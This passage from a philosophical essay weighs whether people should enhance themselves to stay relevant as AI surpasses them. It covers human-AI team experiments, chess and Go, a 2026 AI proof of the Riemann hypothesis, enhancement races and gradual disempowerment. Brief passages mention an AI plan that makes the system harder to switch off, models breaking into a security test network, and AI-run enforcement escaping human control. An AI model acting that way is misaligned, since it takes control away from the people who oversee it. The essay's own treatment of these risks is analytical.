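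Danaher uses the danger of automation to argue for biomedical enhancement on conservative grounds. He imagines a surgeon who has spent a lifetime mastering precise movements and then loses the job to a robot. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses much of what made life meaningful. The hospital could instead have paid for drugs that steadied the surgeon's hands and reduced fatigue.

This is a serious problem for Agar, because relying on machines can destroy the goods he wants to protect. In the decision tree, C and D would be worth less. If automation reduced present internal goods from 10 to 2, radical enhancement would need an advantage of about 7 percentage points instead of 33.

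But steadier hands are a moderate enhancement, of the kind Agar accepts, and they would not keep the surgeon competitive for long if the robots kept improving. Danaher considers the objection that biomedical enhancement may develop too slowly, and replies that the danger is then even more reason to prioritize it. This explains why people would want enhancement sooner, but doesn't show that they could have it in time.

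### What people add to AI

Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of how much the human contributes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it (effect size 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23).

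The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (−0.54). One set of experiments shows the difference clearly, because it used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
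| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one would have had little idea when to overrule the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average.

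These experiments used AI systems that are now old, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. The pattern is still bad news for people who want to remain useful, because as AI improves, more tasks become like spotting fake reviews. AI improved people's results most when it was better than they were (0.74), but in those cases they would have done even better by leaving the task to it.

People may do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need to learn to adapt how they work with AI, and calls for experiments that test this learning. Dividing the work differently might also help. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result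 was positive, but there were too few to rule out chance. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, also gave better results than choosing from a list, perhaps because a person could supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

Medicine provides a more hopeful example. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes that tended to cancel out.

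A simple calculation shows how long this benefit might last. Suppose there are two equally likely diagnoses, each doctor is right 80% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. The odds that one doctor is right are then 4 to 1, and the odds that two who agree are right are 16 to 1. Two doctors should therefore overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time, whose odds are 9 to 1. If the AI is right 98% of the time, its odds are 49 to 1 and it takes three doctors to overrule it. At 99.9% it takes five. Real doctors often make the same mistakes, so it would probably take more.

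People can still contribute without being as intelligent as the AI when they know something it has not been told, such as which side effects a patient would tolerate, or when the task is to decide what they want.

Erler and Müller conclude that as AI surpasses people in more fields, the risk of human obsolescence will probably strengthen the case for fusing people with machines instead of using AI as a tool. That risk will give people a stronger motive for fusion, but the experiments suggest that many people fall short because they don't know when the AI is wrong. A faster connection to the same AI would not fix this, so fusion would also have to improve their judgement. Erler and Müller expect technical difficulties to keep more ordinary tools in use for some time.

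### Results without control

Someone who can't tell when an AI system is wrong may still get excellent results from it, but has little control over it. Danaher calls the political form of this danger "algocracy", in which people cannot understand or take part in the automated decisions that affect them. In his example, the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles used an algorithm to look for false identities among photographs of licensed drivers. When it found two suspiciously similar faces, the system automatically sent a letter cancelling the driver's licence.

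Danaher hopes that cognitive enhancement, education and a legal right to challenge AI systems will help people understand them. The legal right would help immediately, but enhancement would help less because current drugs have only small effects and the systems are becoming more complicated.

Clark is less worried about relying on processes that nobody can inspect, because people already do. Nobody knows how their own brain guides a hand to a cup, and a patient who steers a wheelchair through a brain-computer interface doesn't need to know how it works. But people notice at once if they miss the cup, while an AI adviser's mistakes may take years to show. The adviser's maker can also alter it at any time, whereas no company can change how a person's brain guides their hand.

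The tasks people might give AI also differ in how easily the results can be checked. The Pharaoh didn't need to understand his machines, because he could see whether the pyramid was standing. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody can follow how an AI system found it. But no quick test exists for a thirty-year economic plan. A government that adopted one because the AI had been right before might enjoy years of growth and still be unable to tell whether the plan was also making the AI harder to switch off.

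## Whether human activity keeps its value when machines do it better

If AI can find cures and write economic plans, people still have to decide which activities are worth doing themselves. Moderate critics such as Agar think people can have good reason to take part in an activity, watch others do it and admire those who do it well, even while admitting that a machine is better at it. If so, being overtaken by AI is a much weaker reason to want radical enhancement. The claim is easier to accept for hobbies than for jobs, because an employer or a patient usually wants the result and may not care who produced it.

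### Chess, Go and running

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone, and people have kept playing. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, although many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of them. Agar predicted that human games would always interest spectators more than Deep Blue's. Tournaments ban players who secretly consult a computer, even though its moves would be better, because the point is to see what a person can find.

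For some years after 1997, people could still improve a computer's play. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters. In 2014 Philosophical Disquisitions still described such teams as better than computers alone. That advantage has almost disappeared. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over each move, nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw, so the human rarely adds enough to win. People still play chess, even though they now add little to a computer's play.

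Go is a less comfortable example. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019 and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human was not enough. A moderate critic can point out that Lee could have pursued other goals, but can't tell him that he was wrong about his own goal.

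Other Go professionals kept playing and improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. Some of the improvement could come from memorising the programs' openings, and better play isn't necessarily more enjoyable. Professionals in China, Japan and South Korea still compete in 2026, though they now learn much of their craft from machines.

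Runners faced this problem long before computers, since almost anyone on a bicycle can outpace a marathon champion. Humanoid robots are a closer comparison because they run on two legs. At a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the fastest robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human record of about 57 minutes. One week after that, Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first time anyone had run an official marathon in under two hours. His run settled the argument that began with Gebrselassie's run in 2008. The robot's win did not diminish Sawe's achievement, because the argument was about how fast a person could run.

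### The Riemann hypothesis

People use theorems they didn't prove, whereas nobody outside the sport needs a marathon time. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anyone waiting for an answer like that has little reason to prefer a human proof that arrives decades after a machine's.

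On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community confirmed it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement. Alpöge had guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He felt he had lost "a principal guiding light", but he was also in awe. He singled out one of Claude's suggestions, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

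Alpöge's delight in Claude's suggestion counts against Agar's view that people take little interest in a machine's feats because they can't think like a machine. Alpöge enjoyed the suggestion because he knew enough to see how surprising it was. Perhaps people care less about whether a human had an idea than about whether a human can follow it.

Few people could follow the whole proof. It is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand, share and check them without having to trust anyone else. The proof did settle whether the hypothesis is true, and all those conditional results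 now stand, so "empty" is too strong, but mathematicians did not gain the understanding that used to come with such an answer.

Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians want to solve problems, understand the world, train their successors and create things of lasting beauty. They seldom needed to separate these goals, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others, and the number of solved problems was a fair measure of them all. AI can now produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, so that number has become a poor measure. Tao would therefore give more credit for explaining proofs and working them into the standard theory.

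*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives a historical example of the difference. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof. Évariste Galois later showed how symmetries among an equation's solutions determine whether it can be solved with arithmetic and roots, and his theory transformed algebra.

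Explaining proofs may not remain human work either. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft guide to the new proof, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written with three AI systems by 22 November. The draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several other efforts to shorten, explain or extend the proof, many of which also used AI. But even with an excellent guide written by a machine, anyone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true still has to study, and that gives mathematicians a reason to continue even if AI becomes better at every other part of the work.

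### What mathematicians say about their motives

Little has changed for amateurs. In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, shoubidouwah (2026) describes opening a topology textbook with pleasure on the day AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, and explaining symmetry to a child. The essay argues that people will still make discoveries all the time: "We will just never be the first." This was not much of a loss for the writer, who had never expected to be first.

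Professionals have more at stake. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that discovering an idea is enjoyable even when somebody else already knows it. But papers written with a lot of AI help brought Sadhukhan far less happiness than months of struggle with a problem. Some colleagues also depend on recognition and the hope of an original contribution to keep them going. Sadhukhan thinks that telling them simply to enjoy learning is an inadequate answer to what they may be losing.

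*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October, before the Riemann proof. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey reached respondents through colleagues and word of mouth, so the figure may not represent the whole profession. It also combines people who feared for their jobs with people who had lost interest in the work.

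Some of the written answers are clearly about interest. One respondent said that papers based on AI-discovered proofs were good for a CV, but added, "I am not proud of them." Another would rather leave than do mathematics that relied on AI as much as possible. According to DeepTech's *Young mathematicians lose heart* (2026), more than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it. Some used it because they feared falling behind colleagues who did. This suggests that competition can make a human activity lose value even when nobody forbids the old way of doing it.

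Mathematical institutions still reward people mainly for being first. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its president says the rules date from before AI. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that, as of 4 December, the institute had not decided whether to pay for the AI's proof. Tao suggests that universities and prize committees could reward teaching and explanation more. That would help people who enjoy those activities, but it would do less for someone who became a mathematician to find what nobody had found before.

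Moderate critics are therefore right that mathematics can remain worth doing, but the people who do it may have to want something different from it. They can still enjoy understanding a proof that a machine found first, though they often lose the pride of having added something to human knowledge.

### Whether people prefer work by humans

People might still earn a living from work that machines do better if audiences and customers care who made it. Psychologists test whether people care by showing participants the same work, but telling some that a person made it and others that AI did. A difference in the two groups' average ratings then reflects what they were told.

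*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews many experiments of this kind. AI labels made people like paintings less and rate them as less beautiful, profound and valuable, and also reduced the appeal of music. But *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Ragot, Martin and Cojean in which the label had only small effects on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, someone who saw the human label would then give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if labels made no difference.

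Pictures outside the laboratory often have no label saying whether AI made them, so Chen and colleagues studied what people believe without one. They analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median participant got 60% right. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjustment for differences between people and between pictures. Among participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite.

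The pattern could mean that people enjoy a picture more if they think a human made it, or that they assume a human made it because they enjoy it. Participants named their favourite after making all their judgements, so the test can't separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point people gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge the poet human. Yet the AI poems received higher ratings on average.

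Many people want work by a human, which is some comfort to human artists, but they can't reliably recognise it, and a dishonest seller can label an AI picture as human-made. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They might behave differently when spending their own money, especially if the AI version was much cheaper.

### Agar's social-digital economy

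In *How to be human in the digital economy*, Agar proposes combining two economies. In the digital economy, efficiency matters most, so machines do work that depends on processing data. In the social economy, people do jobs in which the recipient wants to deal with another human mind. According to Penguin Random House's summary, Agar accepts that a machine can count pills and pour coffee, but thinks people want nurses and baristas with minds like their own. He wants society to reject automation in some of these jobs.

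This partly answers the objection that people value most work for its results. A patient who needs an operation wants the surgeon who makes the fewest mistakes, human or not, and Agar lists surgeons and airline pilots among the workers machines could replace. But people value many jobs for both the results and the human contact. A hospital could let a machine calculate a patient's dose and pay a nurse to explain it, notice that the patient is frightened and stay for a while. The nurse's company would be valuable even if the machine made better medical decisions.

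Whether such work would pay enough is less clear. Suppose machines provide the ordinary service almost free, so a worker's income comes entirely from what customers will pay extra for a human. The worker can then earn at most that extra payment multiplied by the number of customers. The figures in the table are invented.

| Worker | Extra payment per customer | Customers per hour | Most the worker could earn per hour |
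|---|---|---|---|
| Barista | $0.20 | 40 | $8 |
| Hairdresser | $10 | 2 | $20 |
| Home nurse | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Musician in a concert hall | $2 | 300 | $600 |

A slight preference for humans is enough for a musician with a large audience to earn a living, but not for a barista, who serves far fewer people. A nurse needs a single patient to value an hour of human company at a full hour's wage. Seeing ten patients an hour might earn the nurse more, but care takes time, and those patients would lose much of what makes a human nurse worth having.

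Pay would also depend on how many people wanted these jobs and how much money their customers had. Accountants and drivers who lost their work to machines might all look for social jobs at once, which would push wages down. Cheap machine-made goods would leave customers with more to spend on human services, but only if they still had an income. If most of the money went to the owners of the machines, people might earn a good living serving a few rich households but very little serving anyone else.

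A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could help with this. According to NZ Books, Agar fears that a flat payment would widen the divide between people who own the latest machines and people who have lost their jobs to them. But a basic income could also support the social economy, because people could afford more human services and those who provide them could refuse the worst jobs.

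That matters because working with people can be unpleasant. The reviewer for NZ Books notes that drivers and hospitality contractors often work long hours in several jobs, and doubts that they would call this humanising. The reviewer also prefers to write and design teaching materials alone, and Agar's plan offers less to such people. A novelist could still sell books to readers who wanted a human author, but would face the same problem with labels as a painter. Agar has described a good role for sociable people, and perhaps a decent living for some of them, but it isn't clear that his economy would support everyone.

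### Danaher's two utopias

Danaher is much less attached to work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that machines could make people largely obsolete in the workplace and that this would be welcome, because paid work makes many people's lives worse. But he worries that automation could also deprive people of achievement and of an understanding of the world around them. He compares two ways to live well despite this.

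In the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep doing the things that matter most. The same hope motivates merging with AI. Danaher sees the appeal, since becoming cyborgs would keep people involved in science and other important projects. But he worries that it could prolong the competition and drudgery of working life, and the necessary technology may not arrive soon.

In the virtual utopia, people stop trying to keep that role and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits whose outcomes have little practical importance. A village chess club would count, because the virtual utopia doesn't require a computer simulation. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but then they would not be playing golf. For the same reason,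 golf would still have a point even if a machine never missed a putt.

Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. It requires no enhancement, though moderate enhancement would fit into it easily, and people could start with activities they already enjoy. They would still need an income and some assurance that whoever controlled the machines would keep providing for them.

### Achievement when little depends on it

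A common objection to the virtual utopia is that games could not fill a whole life. This is fair if "games" means chess and golf, but people could also learn languages, restore furniture, study mathematics or put on plays. Friendship and family life would continue too. A father who teaches his daughter to swim gives her something that a better instructor could not, because she will also remember that he taught her. Writing in Prospect, Sasha Mudd similarly argues that people value learning apart from anything it produces, because it develops curiosity, patience and the ability to think for oneself.

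A more troubling objection is that achievements in a virtual utopia would lack importance. Developing a vaccine is difficult and saves lives, while winning a chess tournament is only difficult. If AI did all the work like vaccine development, people could still achieve difficult things, but hardly any that the world needed.

The history of chess shows that people will devote years to something with no practical consequences. It is only partial evidence, though, because they did so while other people's work still mattered, and most players had jobs and duties away from the board. Nobody has yet observed a society in which hardly anything people achieve makes a practical difference. The young mathematicians are perhaps the nearest example, and many of them are thinking of leaving. But they still have careers to worry about, so their reaction may be weak evidence of how people with secure incomes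 would respond.

Human ability might also keep some practical importance. Sadhukhan argues that if AI became a source of danger, people would need to reason about what was happening without relying on it. Someone who studied mathematics partly for that reason would be doing more than playing a game, even if the need never arose, much as a volunteer firefighter's training is worthwhile in a year without fires. But a society needs only a limited number of people with such skills, and they could help only if they understood the AI systems well enough.

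Some people would lose the chance to do what they most wanted. A biologist who had always hoped to cure a disease might not be consoled by playing golf or rediscovering a known cure. Radical enhancement would restore that chance only if it let the biologist find cures that AI could not. Otherwise the biologist would be like Lee Sedol, who was extremely good at Go but still not as good as a machine.

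## Whether accepting AI superiority removes the motive to race

Lee Sedol gave up professional Go because of a machine, but much of the pressure to improve comes from other people. A lawyer who admits that AI drafts better contracts may still want to outperform other lawyers. "Keeping up" can refer to three races, and accepting that AI is superior ends only the race against AI.

### Three races

In a race against machines, people enhance themselves to keep up with AI. Chalmers, for example, wants to be a peer of superintelligent machines. Even some supporters of enhancement think people would lose this race. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the website of Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T, the first mass-market car. Engineers could in principle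 build a horse as fast as a racing car, but they would have built the racing car long before.

When applicants, students or firms race against each other, they often compete for a positional good, such as first place in a class, whose worth to its owner depends on having more of it than others. Robert Sparrow's *Enhancement and obsolescence* warns of an "enhanced rat race" of this kind.

States race for security or influence. A government that drops out of an arms race may put its whole population at risk, while someone who stops chasing a promotion loses only the promotion.

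### What acceptance does for the five aims

Acceptance, which means giving up the wish to equal AI, helps most with standing and a worthwhile life, two of the five aims that make up "relevance". A chess player who doesn't mind losing to a computer has no reason to want a chip to help beat it, and people can go on enjoying an activity after machines overtake them, as they have with chess and mathematics. But the same player may still want the chip in order to become the best in the club.

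Someone who fully accepts AI's superiority can still lose their job to it, and acceptance alone won't help them understand its decisions.

Control of superintelligence also has to come from elsewhere, and Agar once expected AI research to provide it. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve, such as making longer-lasting car batteries, from those they can't, such as fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. He put the control of superintelligence in the first group. He thought AI would learn to plan and act in the world only gradually, giving people ample protection. His example was IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a New Zealand city, but could not plan a trip there.

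That example is now out of date, since OpenAI's models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network without human help. Agar may still be right that engineers can control AI without anyone matching its intelligence, but if he is wrong, accepting that AI is superior will not make it safer.

### Two rivals

People might race to enhance themselves even if nobody hopes to catch up with AI. In an example with invented figures, Ana and Ben are lawyers who compete for the same clients. Each can get an enhancement whose drawbacks, including its price and medical risk, add up to 2. An enhanced lawyer takes work worth 3 from an unenhanced rival. If both enhance, neither takes work from the other.

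| | Ben does not enhance | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not enhance | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −3, Ben +1 |
| Ana enhances | Ana +1, Ben −3 | Ana −2, Ben −2 |

If Ben doesn't enhance, Ana gains 3 and loses 2 by enhancing, so she should enhance. If Ben does enhance, she loses 2 by enhancing and 3 by not enhancing, so she should still enhance. The same reasoning applies to Ben. In this prisoner's dilemma, both enhance and end up at −2, although both would have been at 0 if neither had.

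Now suppose AI does the legal work so well that clients hardly care which lawyer they hire, and an enhanced lawyer can take only 1 from a rival. Ana would lose 1 by enhancing alone. If Ben enhanced, she would lose 2 if she enhanced too, but only 1 if she didn't. So neither lawyer enhances and the race stops, even if both bitterly resent the machine, because they have too little to gain from outdoing each other.

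But clients might choose the lawyer who directs AI best. If the enhancement helps with that, the prize could stay at 3. It could even rise to 30, because one lawyer with good AI systems might serve every client in town. At 30, Ana and Ben would race harder, even though they agree that AI is a better lawyer than either of them.

The general condition needs three quantities. Let *c* be the cost of the enhancement, *v* the value it takes from an unenhanced rival, and *b* any benefit it brings its owner whatever the rival does, such as better health. Each person does better by enhancing when *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. If both do so, each ends up with *b* − *c*, which is a loss when *b* is less than *c*. A race that harms both therefore occurs when:

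*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*

In the original example, *b* is 0, *c* is 2 and *v* is 3. If the enhancement also gave each lawyer health worth 2.5, the race would leave both 0.5 better off.

How far AI surpasses people is not part of the condition, so it matters only if it changes one of the three quantities. The same is true of people's acceptance of AI's superiority. Acceptance would slow the race if it made people care less about outranking one another, but someone can accept that AI is superior and still compete fiercely with colleagues.

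A race that AI had stopped could restart if enhancement became less harmful. With a prize of only 1, Ana and Ben would race again if the enhancement harmed each of them by 0.5. This is awkward for moderate critics, since the mild and safe enhancements they accept are the ones people would take for a small advantage. However, the new race would do less harm, at 0.5 each instead of 2.

Equal access would make the race fairer but wouldn't remove the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Sydney Olympics, where the International Olympic Committee gave every team a new kind of fast swimsuit. That works well for a swimsuit, which doesn't harm its wearer. If a government gave Ana and Ben an enhancement with serious medical risks, both would bear the risks and neither would gain on the other. A fine of more than 1 on each enhanced lawyer would work better, because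 neither would then have a reason to enhance, whatever the other did.

### Colleagues and employers

Some advocates of merging expect adoption to spread in this way. When Phoenix predicts that a colleague will get a brain chip first, he doesn't mention competing with machines. In the passage the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, he compares people who will refuse the chip with those who held out for a while against the smartphone, which people bought without any aim of outperforming it. But this forecast comes from someone who wants people to merge with AI, and a phone is much easier to give up than an implant.

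The young mathematicians who use AI because they fear falling behind colleagues are better evidence, because they are describing what they already do. They know that AI is very good at mathematics, but they still compete with one another. However, using external assistance requires far less sacrifice than surgery, so their case shows that the motive survives without showing how much people would give up for it.

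Employers could also make the decision. Erler and Müller consider a company that requires its staff to wear headsets that improve concentration by monitoring brain activity. Some Chinese schools have tried a similar headband on pupils, though critics doubt that such devices measure attention reliably. Erler and Müller are not sure that compulsion would be wrong in itself if the device stayed outside the body, since employers already require training. But compulsion changes the calculation in the example, because the employer gets most of the prize while the worker bears much of the burden. A firm might therefore find a race worthwhile even when no worker would choose it.

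Data on pay and hiring would help to show which version of the example is coming true. If AI is shrinking the prize, the most able people in a job where AI outperforms people should earn little more than the rest. If the prize goes to those who direct AI best, the pay gap should widen, and employers should hire fewer people at much higher pay. Labour's share of US GDP can't settle the question. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60% for over a century, but almost all of that period came before AI could do much professional work, and a steady share could hide large changes in which workers get the money.

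### Military augmentation

Armed forces have stated the competitive motive more openly than most employers. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), British and German defence planners warned that countries may have to augment people or "risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will". They expected adversaries to have fewer ethical and legal scruples, and thought a new arms race was possible unless governments talked early and often. The document is not official policy. In a 2021 blog post, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, part of the British armed forces, added that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare.

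The planners use "augmentation" to cover both optimisation, which takes performance up to the limit of a person's biological potential, and enhancement, which goes beyond that limit. Even binoculars count as an enhancement of sight. The planners thought armed forces could make large gains cheaply through optimisation, such as better sleep and nutrition. They considered gene editing and brain interfaces potentially much more powerful but technically immature.

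They also accepted that machines were rapidly outpacing people in processing power, speed and endurance. But they still saw a reason to augment people. They argued that future wars would go to whoever best combined people with machines, and that augmentation would help to connect the two. This is the version of the example in which the prize goes to whoever directs AI best. However, in 2021 they still believed that humans were unrivalled in general intelligence, so they had not accepted that AI was superior in every respect.

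The interest has continued, though the work has been fairly modest. *Cyborg Dawn?* (2023), by the British campaign group Drone Wars, says that the government's Defence Technology Framework lists gene editing and human-machine interfaces as areas of interest. It describes projects at the defence research laboratory on personalised nutrition, gut microbes and augmented reality. The government's 2023 Defence Command Paper again presented augmentation as a way to transform the armed forces.

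In *Military Human Augmentation* (Wavell Room, 2025), British Army surgeons Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein compared these ambitions with the scientific literature. They found that only exoskeletons and remote health sensors were close to use, and that there was almost no human research on military implants or genetic changes. They also argued that uncrewed systems achieve the same military effect at a tiny fraction of the cost, because they put fewer people at risk and factories can mass-produce them. They doubted that augmented soldiers would have changed the strategic situation in Iraq, Afghanistan or Ukraine.

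Machines do seem to be reducing the military advantage of enhancing soldiers. An army gains little from a soldier who can carry twice the load if a cheap ground vehicle can carry ten times as much. But Milne and Eisenstein add that cognitive or social augmentation might matter more than physical strength, and a commander of drones could still benefit from it. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese armed forces are considering brain interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions. Whether this becomes a serious race depends on whether the interfaces help. If Zheng and Meister are right that the brain makes choices at about 10 bits a second, a faster connection will not make a commander decide much faster.

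A state can also respond to a rival's augmented soldiers without copying them. The British and German planners note that protection may not require augmentation, and Milne and Eisenstein point out that an enemy could hack a connected device or use its signals to find the wearer. Good countermeasures would reduce what the rival gains from augmentation, which would weaken both sides' motive to race.

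### When acceptance becomes surrender

People who stop trying to match AI might also lose the ability to refuse it anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need their participation. Firms need workers and customers, and most customers get their money from work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, people will still have votes and legal rights, but institutions will have much less reason to act on what people want.

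Rentier states live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. AI could have a similar effect. It could go further by letting dictators replace the human police they now need, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, with an automated force that might not refuse.

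Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps slower human officials may fall behind its neighbours. People can lose influence without anyone wanting it, because each decision to delegate can be sensible on its own, much like Ana's decision to enhance.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous but can't direct the economy or the state. In the absolute case, they may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use. A basic income would only partly solve the problem, because people would depend on the state for income when it no longer relied on them.

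This is a serious objection to acceptance, but it supports radical enhancement only weakly. Enhancement would make institutions need people again only if enhanced people added something that AI alone could not. If only a few enhanced people did, institutions would need those few, and everyone else's position would be unchanged.

Delegating a task to AI is also different from giving up the power to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Suppose a parliament lets AI draft the national budget. If members can reject the draft and enough officials could write another, the country has accepted that AI is better at budgets but has kept control of them. If no one else could still write a budget and rejecting the draft would close the hospitals,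 the country has nearly surrendered that control, even though members still vote.

### Whether people would lose influence

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that societies would let this happen with so little resistance. He argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise against AI, and the conflict could begin well before the most capable systems arrive. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But resistance is most effective while institutions still need the people who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

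Tom Davidson replies differently in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will own the companies and machines, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want, it can also advise owners and officials truthfully and warn them when they are about to lose power. Davidson therefore thinks power is more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by everyone.

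That is little comfort to most people, who own few shares and hold no office. People with formal power can also lose real control. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King does not set the rates. Davidson's argument is most useful as a warning that aligned AI is not enough, because it also matters whose wishes the AI follows.

### Protecting influence without matching AI

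A moderate critic can reply that people's rights have never depended on being the most able. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments seek their votes and courts protect their savings. Agar does not recommend passive acceptance either. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Nicholas Agar*, he thinks humans "will have to insist on their relevance in a digital age".

*How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise treats the remedies as mainly political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers what should happen if AI became better than people at running a central bank or distributing welfare. A society might keep people involved even if this is less efficient, and law would be a key way to stop competition from eroding that commitment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026)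 proposes constitutional limits on what governments may delegate and compulsory spending on human institutions.

Others doubt that law can do this. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "a dangerous misconception" to think that present law and politics will be adequate, and argues that they are already helping to legalise forms of power beyond human control. Kulveit and colleagues recommend human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more these limits cost, the harder companies and states will try to evade them.

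The reply works only if the law binds the people who control AI as well as everyone else. Pensioners are safe partly because working people share their interests, expect to grow old themselves, and staff the courts and the police. If AI did that work, a judgment against the government could be enforced only if the automated police obeyed the court even when ministers told them not to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that enforcement by AI could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control it, and that perfect enforcement could obstruct attempts to reform the law.

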